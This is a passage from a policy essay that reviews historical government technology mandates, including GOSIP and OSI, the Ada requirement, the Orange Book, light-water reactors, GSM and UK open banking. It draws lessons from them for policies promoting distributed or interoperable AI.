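Agencies had good reasons to use this freedom. Boland had expected most major vendors to offer a full range of compliant products by the August 1990 deadline, but in 1991 *GOSIP Overview* found only a "smattering" of certified products and described those on sale as generally immature. The standards for routing, network management and directory services were also unfinished when the requirement began, according to Cerf and Mills. In 1992, NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* still told users that complete open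 solutions were not available.

The Corporation for Open Systems was set up in 1986 as a non-profit body to promote OSI and test OSI products. In 1987 it chose TCP/IP for its own internal network because its computer supplier, Sun Microsystems, did not yet support OSI, according to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*.

Committee compromises caused further trouble. Two products could both follow the OSI standards and still be unable to communicate if their makers had chosen different options. GOSIP addressed this by specifying which options to use, but about ten other governments had written or were writing their own profiles. Some built theirs on datagrams and others on connections, so the old dispute reappeared between countries. The second American version, issued in 1991, added an optional connection-based service.

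Meanwhile, TCP/IP already worked, so an organisation that had it gained little by replacing it. A new user could reach more people by joining the larger TCP/IP network. A government that wanted AI agents to communicate through a protocol other than those developers already use would face the same obstacle.

### The withdrawal, and what survived

NIST set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel at the request of the White House budget office to reconsider the policy. In May 1994 the panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. It recommended that agencies weigh technical merit and the state of the market as well as a protocol's formal status. NIST proposed the necessary changes that September, and its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) announced the end of the GOSIP requirement in May 1995.

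The gap between buying and using came up again during this revision. In *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, Medin (1994) told fellow network engineers that the draft would extend the standard from acquisition alone to "acquisition and use". The draft's applicability clause did encourage agencies to acquire and use products based on open standards, but the approved version covers only acquisition. The policy was voluntary by then, so the wording had little practical effect.

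The 1995 standard kept most of GOSIP's objectives, including connecting machines from different manufacturers and lowering costs through competition. By then, TCP/IP was becoming the de facto standard worldwide. The government therefore got much of the interoperability it had wanted through a design its own policy had tried to replace. A rule requiring only that products from different makers work together could have accepted TCP/IP from the start.

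Two OSI protocols were deployed on a significant scale, X.400 for email and X.500 for directories. The American requirement deserves more credit for X.400 than for X.500. GOSIP included X.400 from the first version, but planners had scheduled X.500 for version 3, and the government dropped the requirement while version 2 was still in force. Websites still prove their identity with certificates in the X.509 format, which is part of the X.500 family.

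### Openness, subsidy and timing

Russell argues that OSI's commitment to openness was its fatal flaw. ISO's rules let any interested party take part in the design, including companies that stood to gain from delay. Hundreds of engineers attended the meetings and argued over points as small as the difference between "will comply" and "should comply". Bachman had predicted much of this in 1978, when he called the organisational problem alone "incredible". OSI included both datagrams and virtual circuits because it had to satisfy the supporters of each, which is strong evidence for Russell's view.

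But the internet's own standards meetings were also open. In 1992, several leaders recommended considering some OSI technology to solve TCP/IP's routing and addressing problems. Hundreds of engineers protested and then removed those leaders. TCP/IP could survive this because it was already working. Cerf, Kahn and a small group of contractors had designed its core, with steady government money and little need to satisfy competitors. Openness seems to have hurt OSI mainly because so many rivals had to agree before there was a product to use.

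Subsidy is also part of the explanation, although both designs had public support. NIST ran workshops for OSI developers, and its predecessor had built tests and a gateway. But ARPA's money helped produce protocols that people could implement for free, while equipment makers had to buy each paper copy of the OSI standards from ISO. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, recalls that customers could choose something free that they could simply load or something more complete but expensive.

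*The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives more credit to private firms. Start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco grew by serving large organisations that wanted to connect their computers and then their networks, and each new connection made the network more valuable to others. So ARPA's order to switch to TCP/IP in 1983 gave the technology a community of committed users, but it cannot by itself explain why companies with no connection to ARPA bought it too.

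Timing connects these explanations. Committee politics account for much of OSI's delay, and ARPA's spending helps explain why a working alternative was ready in the meantime. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, a supporter of OSI, received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" When the purchase requirement took effect the next year, TCP/IP had been running on the ARPANET for more than seven years. Without TCP/IP, OSI might have had time to mature, though it might still have failed. Louis Pouzin, who had designed the datagram approach, observed in 1991 that even networks built on one company's proprietary design were quicker and easier to set up than OSI.

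## Ada and the Orange Book, two defence rules for building software

GOSIP specified the protocols that an agency's networks had to include, but left each product's internal design to its maker. In 1983 the US Defense Department began two programmes that went further. It ordered contractors to write their most important software in Ada, a programming language it had commissioned, and it published the Orange Book, which set out criteria for grading computer systems partly on their internal structure. Officials expected both to make software more dependable. The department dropped the Ada requirement in 1997, and an international scheme replaced the Orange Book two years later.

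### One language in place of hundreds

The US Defense Department's spending on computer systems rose 51% between 1968 and 1973, even though hardware was becoming much cheaper, according to *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council review that the department requested. One visible cause was the number of programming languages in use. There was no proper count, but estimates ranged from 300 to more than 450, and some languages served a single project or contractor. Each language needed its own trained staff and compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Often only the firm that had written a system could maintain it.

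In 1975 the department set out to define one language for embedded computers, the kind built into weapons and other equipment. Reviewers found no existing language that met all the requirements, so four firms drew up competing designs. In 1979 the department chose Ada, the design from Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull. Ada's supporters expected it to expose mistakes early and to let programmers move code between different makes of computer with few changes. Congress's audit office, GAO (1983), cited an estimate that a single standard language would save $1.5 billion a year.

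### The requirement and its waivers

In June 1983 a Pentagon under secretary, Richard DeLauer, ordered new mission-critical projects to use Ada from the following year. Ada's tools were still immature, and most new systems still used other languages. In 1987 the department therefore broadened the rule. It made Ada the single language for intelligence, command and weapon systems, and required it for all other software unless another approved language would cost less over the software's lifetime. It exempted off-the-shelf commercial products. Congress then added its own rule in the appropriations act for 1991, which required Ada "where cost effective" unless a designated official granted an exemption, as quoted in a U.S. Air Force study of when C++ might merit a waiver.

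A manager who wanted to use a language other than Ada had to apply to a very senior office for a waiver. The policy also treated each system as a whole. The National Research Council describes a project with new flight software, an existing simulator written in C, and ground-test equipment that mixed old and new code. Using Ada only for the flight software might have been sensible, but the policy encouraged the manager either to write all three parts in Ada or to seek a waiver for all three.

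Managers seldom applied for waivers. GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989) counted 15 requests to the Army and Air Force between 1984 and 1987, and officials approved nine of them. The Navy received 43 requests between 1985 and 1987. By July 1988 it had refused only two, and 17 were still pending. The National Research Council later found that the three services had granted 31 waivers since 1992.

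Those 31 waivers cannot account for all the software written in other languages. In 1994, 33% of the department's mission-critical code in third-generation languages, the family that includes Ada, C and Fortran, was in Ada. Another 22% was in C, which had never been on the approved list. Some of the non-Ada code was older than the rule, so the 33% figure does not measure compliance. Still, the council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process. Keller, a trade journalist who covered the policy in 1997, called its enforcement "lackluster and spotty".

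Officials granted most requests to use a language other than Ada, but many managers feared that asking would reflect badly on them. Some used Ada where it made no economic sense, and others used another language without permission. The council also doubted that the approving offices had enough expertise to judge all the requests that full compliance would have produced. GAO's *Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991) reports that practice also differed across the department.

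The department could not easily have caught the evaders, because it had no complete list of projects using Ada. It gave GAO's auditors a list of 123 in October 1987, and about 75 more had turned up by March 1988. It had also spent about $201 million on three organisations that worked on Ada and better software methods, and the services had spent about $190 million on related studies, demonstrations and tools, possibly with some overlap. GAO found no project designed to measure whether Ada saved money in the long run.

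### Ada outside defence, and the end of the rule

The Pentagon had hoped that commercial developers would also adopt Ada, which would have given it a large supply of programmers and tools, but few did. The National Research Council cites an estimate that 90,000 of the 1.92 million professional programmers in the United States, less than 5%, used Ada. Its committee also found more than 1,000 mentions of languages and tools in job advertisements in two big newspapers. Fewer than 3% were for Ada, while C and C++ each had more than 23%.

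Ada struggled partly because good compilers took several years to appear after its release in 1980, and the early ones were slow, unreliable and expensive. Universities had little reason to teach the language, and by 1996 only 6 of the 53 leading computer science programmes offered a course in it. Makers of databases and other commercial components usually supported C first, and an Ada version could follow months or years later at a higher price. Programmers who worried about their careers learned other languages. Meanwhile the commercial software market grew so fast that the department's share of it shrank, although its own need for software had not shrunk.

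The council advised the Pentagon to keep requiring Ada for warfighting software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and to drop the requirement for everything else. Developers of warfighting software had few commercial products to draw on, and the council judged that Ada gave better quality at a lower lifetime cost. In Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use*, the committee's chairman, Barry Boehm, explained that the best logistics and support systems came from combining commercial products, and that Ada offered no advantage for that. The council also recommended spending about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and support, or else abandoning the requirement entirely.

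The council's case for Ada was not conclusive. The council acknowledged that it relied on incomplete data, anecdotes and expert judgement, and its committee included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary who had asked for the review, ended the requirement for all software, including weapons software. Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, told managers to consider Ada among other languages and to choose on engineering grounds. Brown (1997), in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, confirmed that they no longer needed waivers. The office that had promoted Ada since 1980, with a budget of about $4 million a year, was to close in September 1998, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998).

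Ralph Crafts, who worked for an Ada vendor, told Keller that little would change because the Pentagon had never enforced the mandate. He also thought that dropping it was a mistake and would bring back the "software anarchy" of the 1970s. A better argument for Ada is the software already written in it. By 1997 the department had more than 50 million lines of Ada in working weapon systems, with no quick or cheap way to translate them. Because such systems stay in service so long, Ada's place in weapons no longer depended on the rule. Companies with similar needs had also chosen it for commercial aviation, process control and medical instruments. The number of languages in defence software had fallen too, although the council could not tell how much the rule had contributed, since the whole industry was consolidating.

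### The reference monitor and the security kernel

The Orange Book grew out of a narrower problem. In the 1960s, time-sharing computers began to serve many people at once, and the armed forces wanted users with different security clearances to share them. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts that official "tiger teams" succeeded whenever they tried to defeat the security of existing systems. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of secure shared systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

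The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. It must be impossible to bypass, able to protect itself from tampering, and small and simple enough to analyse and test completely. The security kernel implements the reference monitor and works as a primitive operating system underneath the ordinary one.

Suppose a user with Secret clearance runs a program that tries to open a Top Secret file. The kernel compares the two labels and blocks the attempt. If the program tries to open a Secret file, the kernel allows it but prevents the program from copying the contents into an unclassified file. The second check protects against code hidden from the user. In principle, most of the software outside the kernel could then be faulty or even hostile without exposing the file, but programs could still leak information slowly through side effects,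 for instance by locking and unlocking a file in a pattern that another program could read. The monitored gateways that Tomašev and colleagues propose between AI agents rely on the same idea of a small, trusted checkpoint between untrusted parts.

### The classes, and how few products reached the top

The National Security Agency's computer security centre published the Orange Book in August 1983 and evaluated commercial products against it. The counts in the table come from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) and include repeat evaluations of new versions. Each class in the table adds requirements to the one above it.

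| Class | Main additions | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Basic control over who can open files | 1 |
| C2 | Control for each individual user, activity logs, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels that the system enforces whatever its users want | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, a structured design, and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A minimal trusted core that checks every access and withstands tampering | 5 |
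| A1 | Proof that the design specification is consistent with the security model | 4 |

The centre expected vendors to start at C2 and move up to higher classes. Its staff and advisers called B1 the "training wheels" for enforced labels, and thought the important work would happen at B2 and above. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations reached B2 or higher. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had done so. The original SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger.

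Even the lower classes were harder to meet than vendors expected. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and agreed on what the terms meant, but other people did the evaluations. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, an add-on security product, as a candidate for C2. RACF received only C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear old data from reused storage, a step that IBM's engineers thought would slow it down too much. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 systems, beyond the short list in the Orange Book, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers did not use.

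### Eight years on the VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had the idea of a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. It aimed for an A1 rating, finished a feasibility study in 1982, and had a research prototype running by 1984. The kernel grew to nearly 50,000 executable statements, and its formal specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines if the team had completed it. Full testing at outside sites began in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn the A1 rating.

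By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive beside DEC's newest machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential customers complained. Many customers were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations, and US export controls would have interfered with sales even to close allies. DEC cancelled the project in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that cancelling was better business than selling a product that would lose money. He later became the historian of the Orange Book, and he judges the whole scheme as an insider who had already given up on its highest class.

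Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, reports that the trusted core of LOCK, another system that aimed for A1, took 211,000 hours of labour, or about 105 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. LOCK never completed its evaluation either, although the military used a mail filter built on it. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, did get an A1 rating. Development began in 1984 and the rating came in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

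### What "C2 by '92" achieved

With so few products in the high classes, the government focused on C2. A July 1987 directive required federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on multi-user computers that held classified or sensitive information. Officials called the goal "C2 by '92".

Vendors responded somewhat late. Lipner counts 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and 32 by 1998. Evaluations in all classes peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so agencies could hardly buy a commercial system that had not gone through C2 evaluation. This is the best evidence that government purchasing changed ordinary products. Individual file permissions and activity logs are now common, although Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

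Roger Schell, who led the early Air Force work and became deputy director of the evaluation centre, argued that a system properly evaluated at the Orange Book's highest class should never need a security patch. He and some National Security Agency veterans described a Multics system that had run for 20 years without one. Smith is doubtful, because he had used Multics systems whose operators did fix them, and because nobody showed that the unpatched one had stayed secure. Proofs can establish only the properties that someone has specified, and in a 90-day study of the mail filter, ordinary testers found far more flaws than the formal assurance team.

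Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. It set a precedent for government evaluation and eventually led to the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced it, but it also caused researchers and vendors to work for years on features that customers did not want. By the late 1990s, evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the Common Criteria dropped broad evaluations of operating systems in favour of narrow tests of particular features.

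### Market share, slow evaluation and easy exceptions

The government was too small a customer to redirect the industry. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* compares a million government computer users with 100 million users of Microsoft Office. Other customers had different needs, so they did not make up the difference. Banks worried more about unauthorised changes to their records than about disclosure, and they had no system of clearances for the labels to enforce. When Honeywell considered an A1 version of SCOMP for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the rating would open at most 5% more of the market than B3 would, and the company settled for B3. Ada had the same problem, because defence work alone could not support as many programmers, courses and tools as the commercial market did for C.

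Yet the same government did get vendors to meet C2, which required modest additions to products they were already selling. They could sell the result to everyone. To meet A1, they had to build a different product for a few customers. A government buying AI might likewise persuade developers to add logs and permission controls to their standard agents. It would have much more trouble getting them to build a separate, distributed product that private customers did not want.

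Slow evaluation made the high classes even less attractive. Vendors took about three to six years to develop and release a product, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, and newer technology had often superseded the product by the time it was rated. In 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year. Anderson's chapter puts rated products one or two generations behind their commercial rivals, often at ten times the price. AI developers replace their models much faster, so a rating that took years would be useless to them. Delay at the centre does not explain why Ada failed to spread, since Ada programs did not need an Orange Book rating. Nor does it fully explain DEC's decision, because the kernel took eight years just to reach full field tests.

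Exceptions weakened both programmes. The National Academies examined 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989 and found that only 13 specified official security standards, while five had no security requirements. The Air Force adopted a Sybase database product designed for B1 before anyone had rated it, while the criteria for databases were still unfinished. Vendors had little reason to pay for a rating if agencies would buy unrated products.

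Some of these exceptions resulted from the other two problems, though. The Air Force once dropped a C2 requirement from a purchase of personal computers because no conforming machines were available. Strictly enforcing the Ada rule would have meant writing more office and logistics software in Ada, which the National Research Council considered a handicap for that kind of software. Refusing waivers would have made more sense for weapon software, where Ada had working tools, experienced developers and few commercial rivals.

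## Light-water reactors and GSM, two designs governments helped to fix

Ada never spread far beyond defence, but government support helped a single design win most of the world market in two other industries. The light-water reactor became the usual design for nuclear power stations, largely as a side effect of the US Navy choosing it for its submarines. European governments and operators, by contrast, set out to make GSM prevail. They agreed on the digital mobile phone system in 1987, and twenty years later it had more than 2.5 billion users.

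### From submarines to power stations

Most reactors need a moderator, which slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and a coolant, which carries away the heat. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water as both. Because ordinary water absorbs some neutrons, the fuel has to be enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does. Reactors with graphite or heavy water as the moderator can run on natural uranium. In the early 1950s nobody knew which combination would produce the cheapest electricity. Researchers were examining about 100 kinds of reactor in 1955, according to *From Military to Early Civilian Applications* (Di Nucci, 2019).

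By then the Navy was already settling on its own reactor design. Hyman Rickover, who ran its nuclear propulsion programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. Westinghouse developed a pressurised-water reactor, which the Navy installed in the Nautilus in 1954. General Electric (GE) supplied a sodium-cooled rival for the Seawolf, but its superheaters had problems, and the Navy made the pressurised-water design its standard. By 1962 the Navy had 26 nuclear submarines in operation and 30 under construction.

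The first large American civilian plant came out of the same programme. Around 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that controlled nuclear technology, dropped its plans for nuclear surface ships and put the money into a power station. Rickover's organisation and Westinghouse built it at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, where it began supplying electricity in December 1957. President Eisenhower had promoted peaceful nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech four years earlier, and the government wanted a working demonstration. Di Nucci argues that light water was the only design ready for full-scale construction.

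Electricity companies still needed persuading. The AEC helped to pay for demonstration plants of several types and supplied enriched uranium at subsidised prices. In 1962 Congress's atomic energy committee set aside $20 million specifically for large light-water plants. The manufacturers, GE and Westinghouse, then began to subsidise their own product. GE published a price list in 1964, and both companies offered complete plants at a fixed price. Electricity companies ordered 13 of these "turnkey" plants, on which the manufacturers lost more than $1 billion in total.

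GE stopped making the offer in June 1966, but orders kept rising, from 7 reactors in 1965 to 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the earliest commercial plants were not complete until 1968 and 1969, so utilities had few prices or operating results with which to compare designs. Most had committed to light water before they could have known whether it was the best choice.

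The American government also helped to sell the design abroad. In 1959 the AEC and Euratom, the nuclear organisation of the European Union's six founding countries, invited proposals for power stations, which had to use reactor types that American research had already brought to an advanced stage. Approved projects could get cheap loans from the US Export-Import Bank and pay for their fuel later. The programme sold only three plants, but it required American manufacturers to license their designs to European firms or set up European subsidiaries. This let European engineers learn to build light-water reactors themselves.

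Britain and France began with gas-cooled graphite reactors. These produced plutonium for weapons and ran on natural uranium, which mattered because the United States had a near monopoly on enrichment. France switched to light water in 1969, mostly under American licences, and Britain followed a decade later.

### Cowan's argument about learning

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used this history to test a theory about lock-in. When competing technologies improve with use, which economists call learning by doing, whichever one gets an early lead can come to dominate the market, even if a rival would have been better with the same amount of experience.

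A simple cost curve shows how it works. Let c₁ be the cost of the first plant of a given design, and suppose that costs fall by 10% every time the number built doubles. The nth plant then costs

c(n) = c₁ × 0.9^(log₂ n).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first light-water plant costs 100, the first plant of a rival design costs 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts a design's cost by 10%. The Navy has already paid for 16 light-water reactors, so the latest one costs 100 × 0.9⁴ = 65.6. A utility therefore chooses light water, even though the sixteenth rival plant would cost only 90 × 0.9⁴ = 59. The rival would match light water's current cost at its eighth plant (90 × 0.9³ = 65.6), but no single utility has a reason to pay for the first seven. A government could pay for them, or a group of buyers could share the cost. Each extra light-water order makes this more expensive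 because it lowers the price the rival has to match.

Cowan's main evidence is the order of events. When civilian programmes began in earnest in the early 1960s, light water was already "well advanced along its learning curve", and the other designs never caught up. In 1954 the congressional committee had judged pressurised water the least promising of five civilian technologies because it was so conservative, so the choice did not reflect a consensus that light water had the best prospects. Later buyers also had a reason to follow earlier ones, because users of the same reactor can share information about its performance, accidents and safety rules. Cowan notes that this seemed, at least in retrospect, to have influenced Belgium and Sweden.

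### Was light water inferior?

The US Department of Energy's study gives a simpler explanation for the American result. Light-water reactors proved the most economical and reliable in the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants, and several alternatives failed. This is a serious objection to Cowan's account, but it doesn't refute it. Light-water reactors had already had years of naval development before those trials, so their success could reflect that experience as easily as inherent merit. Di Nucci also reports that some of the best experimental results came from prototypes that developers later abandoned.

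A second reply is that learning was only one of several advantages. Di Nucci accepts much of Cowan's account but considers enriched uranium the most important factor. The American government had built enrichment plants for weapons, and reactor customers did not bear their full cost. American companies could also offer the reactor together with fuel, reprocessing and construction, while Britain was selling a reactor that suited its own closed national system. Britain's experience supports this view. Its first gas-cooled power station started up in 1956, before Shippingport, yet Britain exported only two plants of that type, to Italy and Japan. Being early did not help much without a large market. American domestic demand, by contrast, about equalled demand in the rest of the world from 1963 to 1973.

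Construction costs did not fall steadily as the industry built more reactors. Many of the American plants ordered in the boom ran late and far over budget, partly because manufacturers had scaled up so quickly. By the end of 1970 the industry had accumulated only 11 years of operating experience with reactors of 400 megawatts or more. Operators did learn to get more electricity from existing plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, but that happened with several types of reactor. The cost overruns weaken the idea that each plant made the next one cheaper, but a familiar design still had an advantage over an untried one.

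It is even harder to settle whether a better reactor lost. *Pressuring light water* criticises light-water reactors for their inefficient use of fuel and their waste. But Lyman's (2021) study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better*, disputes the claim that most alternatives now under development are safer or more secure. These comparisons involve newer designs, so they cannot show what a utility should have bought in 1966.

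Britain is the closest thing to a test of rejecting light water, because in 1965 it chose its own Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR) instead. Dungeness B, the first AGR station, came into service 22 years after construction began. Kay (2002), in *Britain counts the cost of wasted energy*, writes that four more stations also ran very late and cost several times their budgets. Kay adds that officials had changed the specifications late so that only a British proposal could easily meet them. The economist David Henderson estimated in 1977 that the programme had lost the country up to £2.1 billion. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) puts his combined estimate for the AGR and the Concorde airliner at about £33 billion in 2023 prices.

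Henderson's figure depends on what light-water reactors would have cost instead. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* checks this against Sizewell B, Britain's only completed light-water plant. On Henderson's assumptions it should have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices, but it cost £2 billion. Although a one-off plant is not a fair guide to the cost of a fleet, the gap suggests that Henderson overstated the loss. Bad management and building few reactors could have made either design expensive in Britain.

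Cowan's explanation of why light water won is stronger than the claim that a better design lost, and it is more useful to anyone hoping to steer a technology. The Navy bought light-water reactors early and repeatedly, and then Congress, the AEC and the manufacturers kept supporting the design until ordinary customers took over, without anyone having to forbid the alternatives. The same approach could help distributed AI if early versions cost more than a single strong model and improved with use, though the buyer would have to keep paying the difference until the distributed designs caught up.

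The dominance of light-water reactors would be hard to reverse. *Pressuring light water* describes how regulators wrote their rules around these reactors, which makes other types harder to license. In a later survey about new plants, American utility executives rejected any radical departure from proven technology, according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*. A more recent article in *Nuclear Engineering International* reports that the developers of Nuward, a small French light-water reactor, decided to redesign it around proven components after talking to customers.

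### GSM's fifteen buyers and a date

In the early 1980s, national monopolies ran most of Europe's mobile networks, on different frequencies and with incompatible equipment. In *The Road To GSM*, Haug (2007) recalls a very fragmented market in which using a phone abroad also raised legal problems. In 1982 CEPT, the association of European postal and telephone administrations, set up the Groupe Spécial Mobile to design a digital system for the whole continent. GSM took its name from the group's initials, and Haug chaired the group for ten years.

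The group compared prototypes in 1986 and agreed on the basic technical parameters in February 1987. Within months, Britain, France, Germany and Italy signed an agreement in Bonn that their network operators would cooperate to offer services on a single standard by 1991, as the Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987* records. In June the European Community reserved radio frequencies, and in September 15 operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum in Copenhagen.

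The frequency allocation was the legally binding part. *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) required member states to reserve 905–914 and 950–959 MHz exclusively for the new service by 1 January 1991. This gave it 9 MHz in each direction, enough to begin. Because some states were still using parts of the wider 890–915 and 935–960 MHz bands for older systems, the directive also required member states to plan for the service to expand into the whole of both bands as demand grew.

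The directive defined the service as a digital one that every member state would provide "to a common specification", and whose users could connect in any other member state. Because it did not describe the technology in detail, the engineers could finish the specification without asking legislators to change the law. In the terms used earlier for AI rules, the directive combined an outcome rule about roaming with a design rule whose contents the engineers would supply.

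In the memorandum, each operator committed to base its next generation of networks on the agreed standard and to have them running in 1991. Ericsson's *All agreed* explains that the commitment to the standard created a market manufacturers could plan for, and that the 1991 date gave the work momentum. The operators also agreed on timetables for buying equipment and on principles for charging one another. Governments strengthened these commitments through licensing. Temple (2007), in *GSM MoU The Commercial Strategy*, describes a policy of licensing two competing operators in each country, explicitly to support GSM.

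Each commitment made the others less risky. For example, a manufacturer in 1988 might be deciding whether to design a GSM phone, with development costs of £100 million (the figures are again invented). If a single country will buy 200,000 phones, development adds £500 to the price of each. If 13 countries will buy 200,000 each, it adds about £38. But the manufacturer can count on the larger market only if all 13 use the same specification, and operators will order only if they have frequencies to run the network on. Without an agreed date, every operator would have been better off waiting for the others to buy first and bring the price down.

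Mobile operators also had strong reasons to use the GSM networks they bought. They earned nothing from a network until customers made calls on it, and they could not use the frequencies reserved for GSM for an alternative. American agencies, by contrast, could buy OSI products and keep using TCP/IP.

GSM also divided control, which makes it relevant to distributed designs. The subscriber's identity is stored on a removable SIM card, so a customer can change phones without asking the network or the phone's maker. The standard specified an open interface between the radio equipment and the switches, which allowed operators to buy them from different suppliers. Open interfaces did not make it equally easy for everyone to compete, though. Temple notes that the large European suppliers shared the technology through cross-licensing deals, which favour companies with patents to trade.

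The schedule slipped only slightly. According to Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones*, engineers froze the first specifications in 1990, the first systems were running in 1991, and the Finnish operator Radiolinja opened commercial service in January 1992. By the end of that year, 13 networks were on the air. In September 2007 the GSMA, the operators' association, counted more than 700 GSM operators in 218 countries and territories (*Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old*, 2007).

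### The American alternative, and CDMA

The United States had less need for a new common standard because its analogue phones already worked nationwide, so the Federal Communications Commission let operators choose their own digital systems. By the late 1990s, operators were using at least four: a digital upgrade of the old analogue system, CDMA, a version of GSM, and a Motorola system used by Nextel. A phone made for one could not use the others' digital networks.

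Mobile phones spread more slowly in the United States. At the end of 2000, roughly two in five Americans had a mobile subscription, compared with about three in five people in Western Europe. GSM may not account for the whole difference, because Americans usually paid to receive mobile calls as well as to make them, and their local calls from landlines were cheap. Either could have slowed adoption under any standard.

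The best argument for the American approach is that it let operators try CDMA, a different way of sharing the airwaves. GSM divides each radio channel into time slots, and phones take turns. With CDMA, phones transmit at the same time over the same wide band, and the receiver uses a code to pick out each one. American operators had already favoured time slots when Qualcomm, then a small company, began promoting CDMA for mobile phones in 1989. If the government had made the industry's first choice compulsory, Qualcomm would have struggled to find an American customer. Instead, several large operators adopted CDMA and showed that it worked. When European engineers designed UMTS, the third-generation successor to GSM, they based its radio link on a wideband form of CDMA.

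CDMA benefited from government support as well as competition. South Korea's government chose it as the national standard, which gave it one of its first large markets. Fourth-generation networks then used a different technique. Still, Europe could draw on CDMA partly because the United States had let carriers use it. If a commitment as broad as GSM's had covered the whole world, nobody would have been outside it to develop the alternative.

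### Choosing before committing

GSM's supporters acted at a good time, when Europe had no established digital network to displace. The directive called the change from analogue to digital a "unique opportunity", since operators would soon have to replace their equipment anyway. The reactor programme had a similar opening in the 1950s, before utilities had invested in any design. AI developers release new models every few months, so there may be frequent chances to change the models, but the software and contracts built around them could last much longer.

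The committed buyers also made up a large part of the market. The fifteen signatories included most of Western Europe's mobile operators, and the American nuclear programme was large enough to influence reactor development worldwide. Britain's programme was not, even though a single public utility placed the orders in England and Wales. For AI, the buyers' share of total AI spending would matter most, and whether they could make a joint commitment depends partly on coordination among AI firms.

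Neither timing nor size helps to identify the right design. Di Nucci argues that the United States gained from testing several kinds of reactor in parallel, while Britain and France each pursued one design until it was difficult to abandon. Even so, American utilities placed most of their early orders before they had results from commercial plants. The GSM group tested prototypes before asking operators to commit. Distributed AI is at an earlier stage than GSM was in 1987, because researchers have not yet tested the limited, monitored kind. A large purchase commitment now would be more like the utilities' orders of 1966 than the GSM operators' commitments.

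Buyers can also limit how long a mistake lasts. The Council of the European Communities' GSM directive reserved the 900 MHz band for GSM. It required the European Commission to report on its implementation by the end of 1996, but it set no date for the reservation to end. UMTS networks were running in Europe by 2003, but they could not use the band until lawmakers amended the directive in 2009, 22 years after the reservation was made.

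## Laws that opened interfaces in banking and messaging

GSM's operators wanted their networks to connect, but large banks and messaging companies have had less reason to open their systems to competitors, since closed systems help them keep customers. British and European authorities have ordered some of them to do so, and in July 2026 the European Commission issued a similar order covering AI assistants on Android phones. These orders are the closest precedents for a law that would make an AI company work with agents it doesn't control.

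### One interface for nine British banks

In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the older, larger banks did not have to work hard enough for their customers. Few people switched banks, partly because they could not easily tell which account would suit the way they used their money. Some apps already offered to work this out from a customer's transactions, but they typically asked for the customer's banking password and copied what appeared on the screen. This gave the app full access to the account, and it could stop working whenever the bank redesigned its website.

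In February 2017 the CMA ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to build an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can use to request data or actions from another. All nine had to use the same commands, data formats and security procedures.

Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to see her account. The app sends her to her own bank, where she logs in and approves the request. The bank then gives the app a digital token that lets it read her balance and transactions without revealing her password. She can cancel this permission later. For a payment, the app fills in the amount and the recipient, she approves them at her bank, and the bank sends the money. Only firms that a financial regulator has authorised can connect.

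The nine banks also had to set up and pay for a separate body, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, to write the standards. The CMA had to approve the trustee who ran it, and the trustee could settle disagreements among the banks, a power that nobody on OSI's committees had. But the arrangement had weaknesses, and the second trustee, Imran Gulamhuseinwala, resigned in 2021 after an independent investigation criticised how the body was run.

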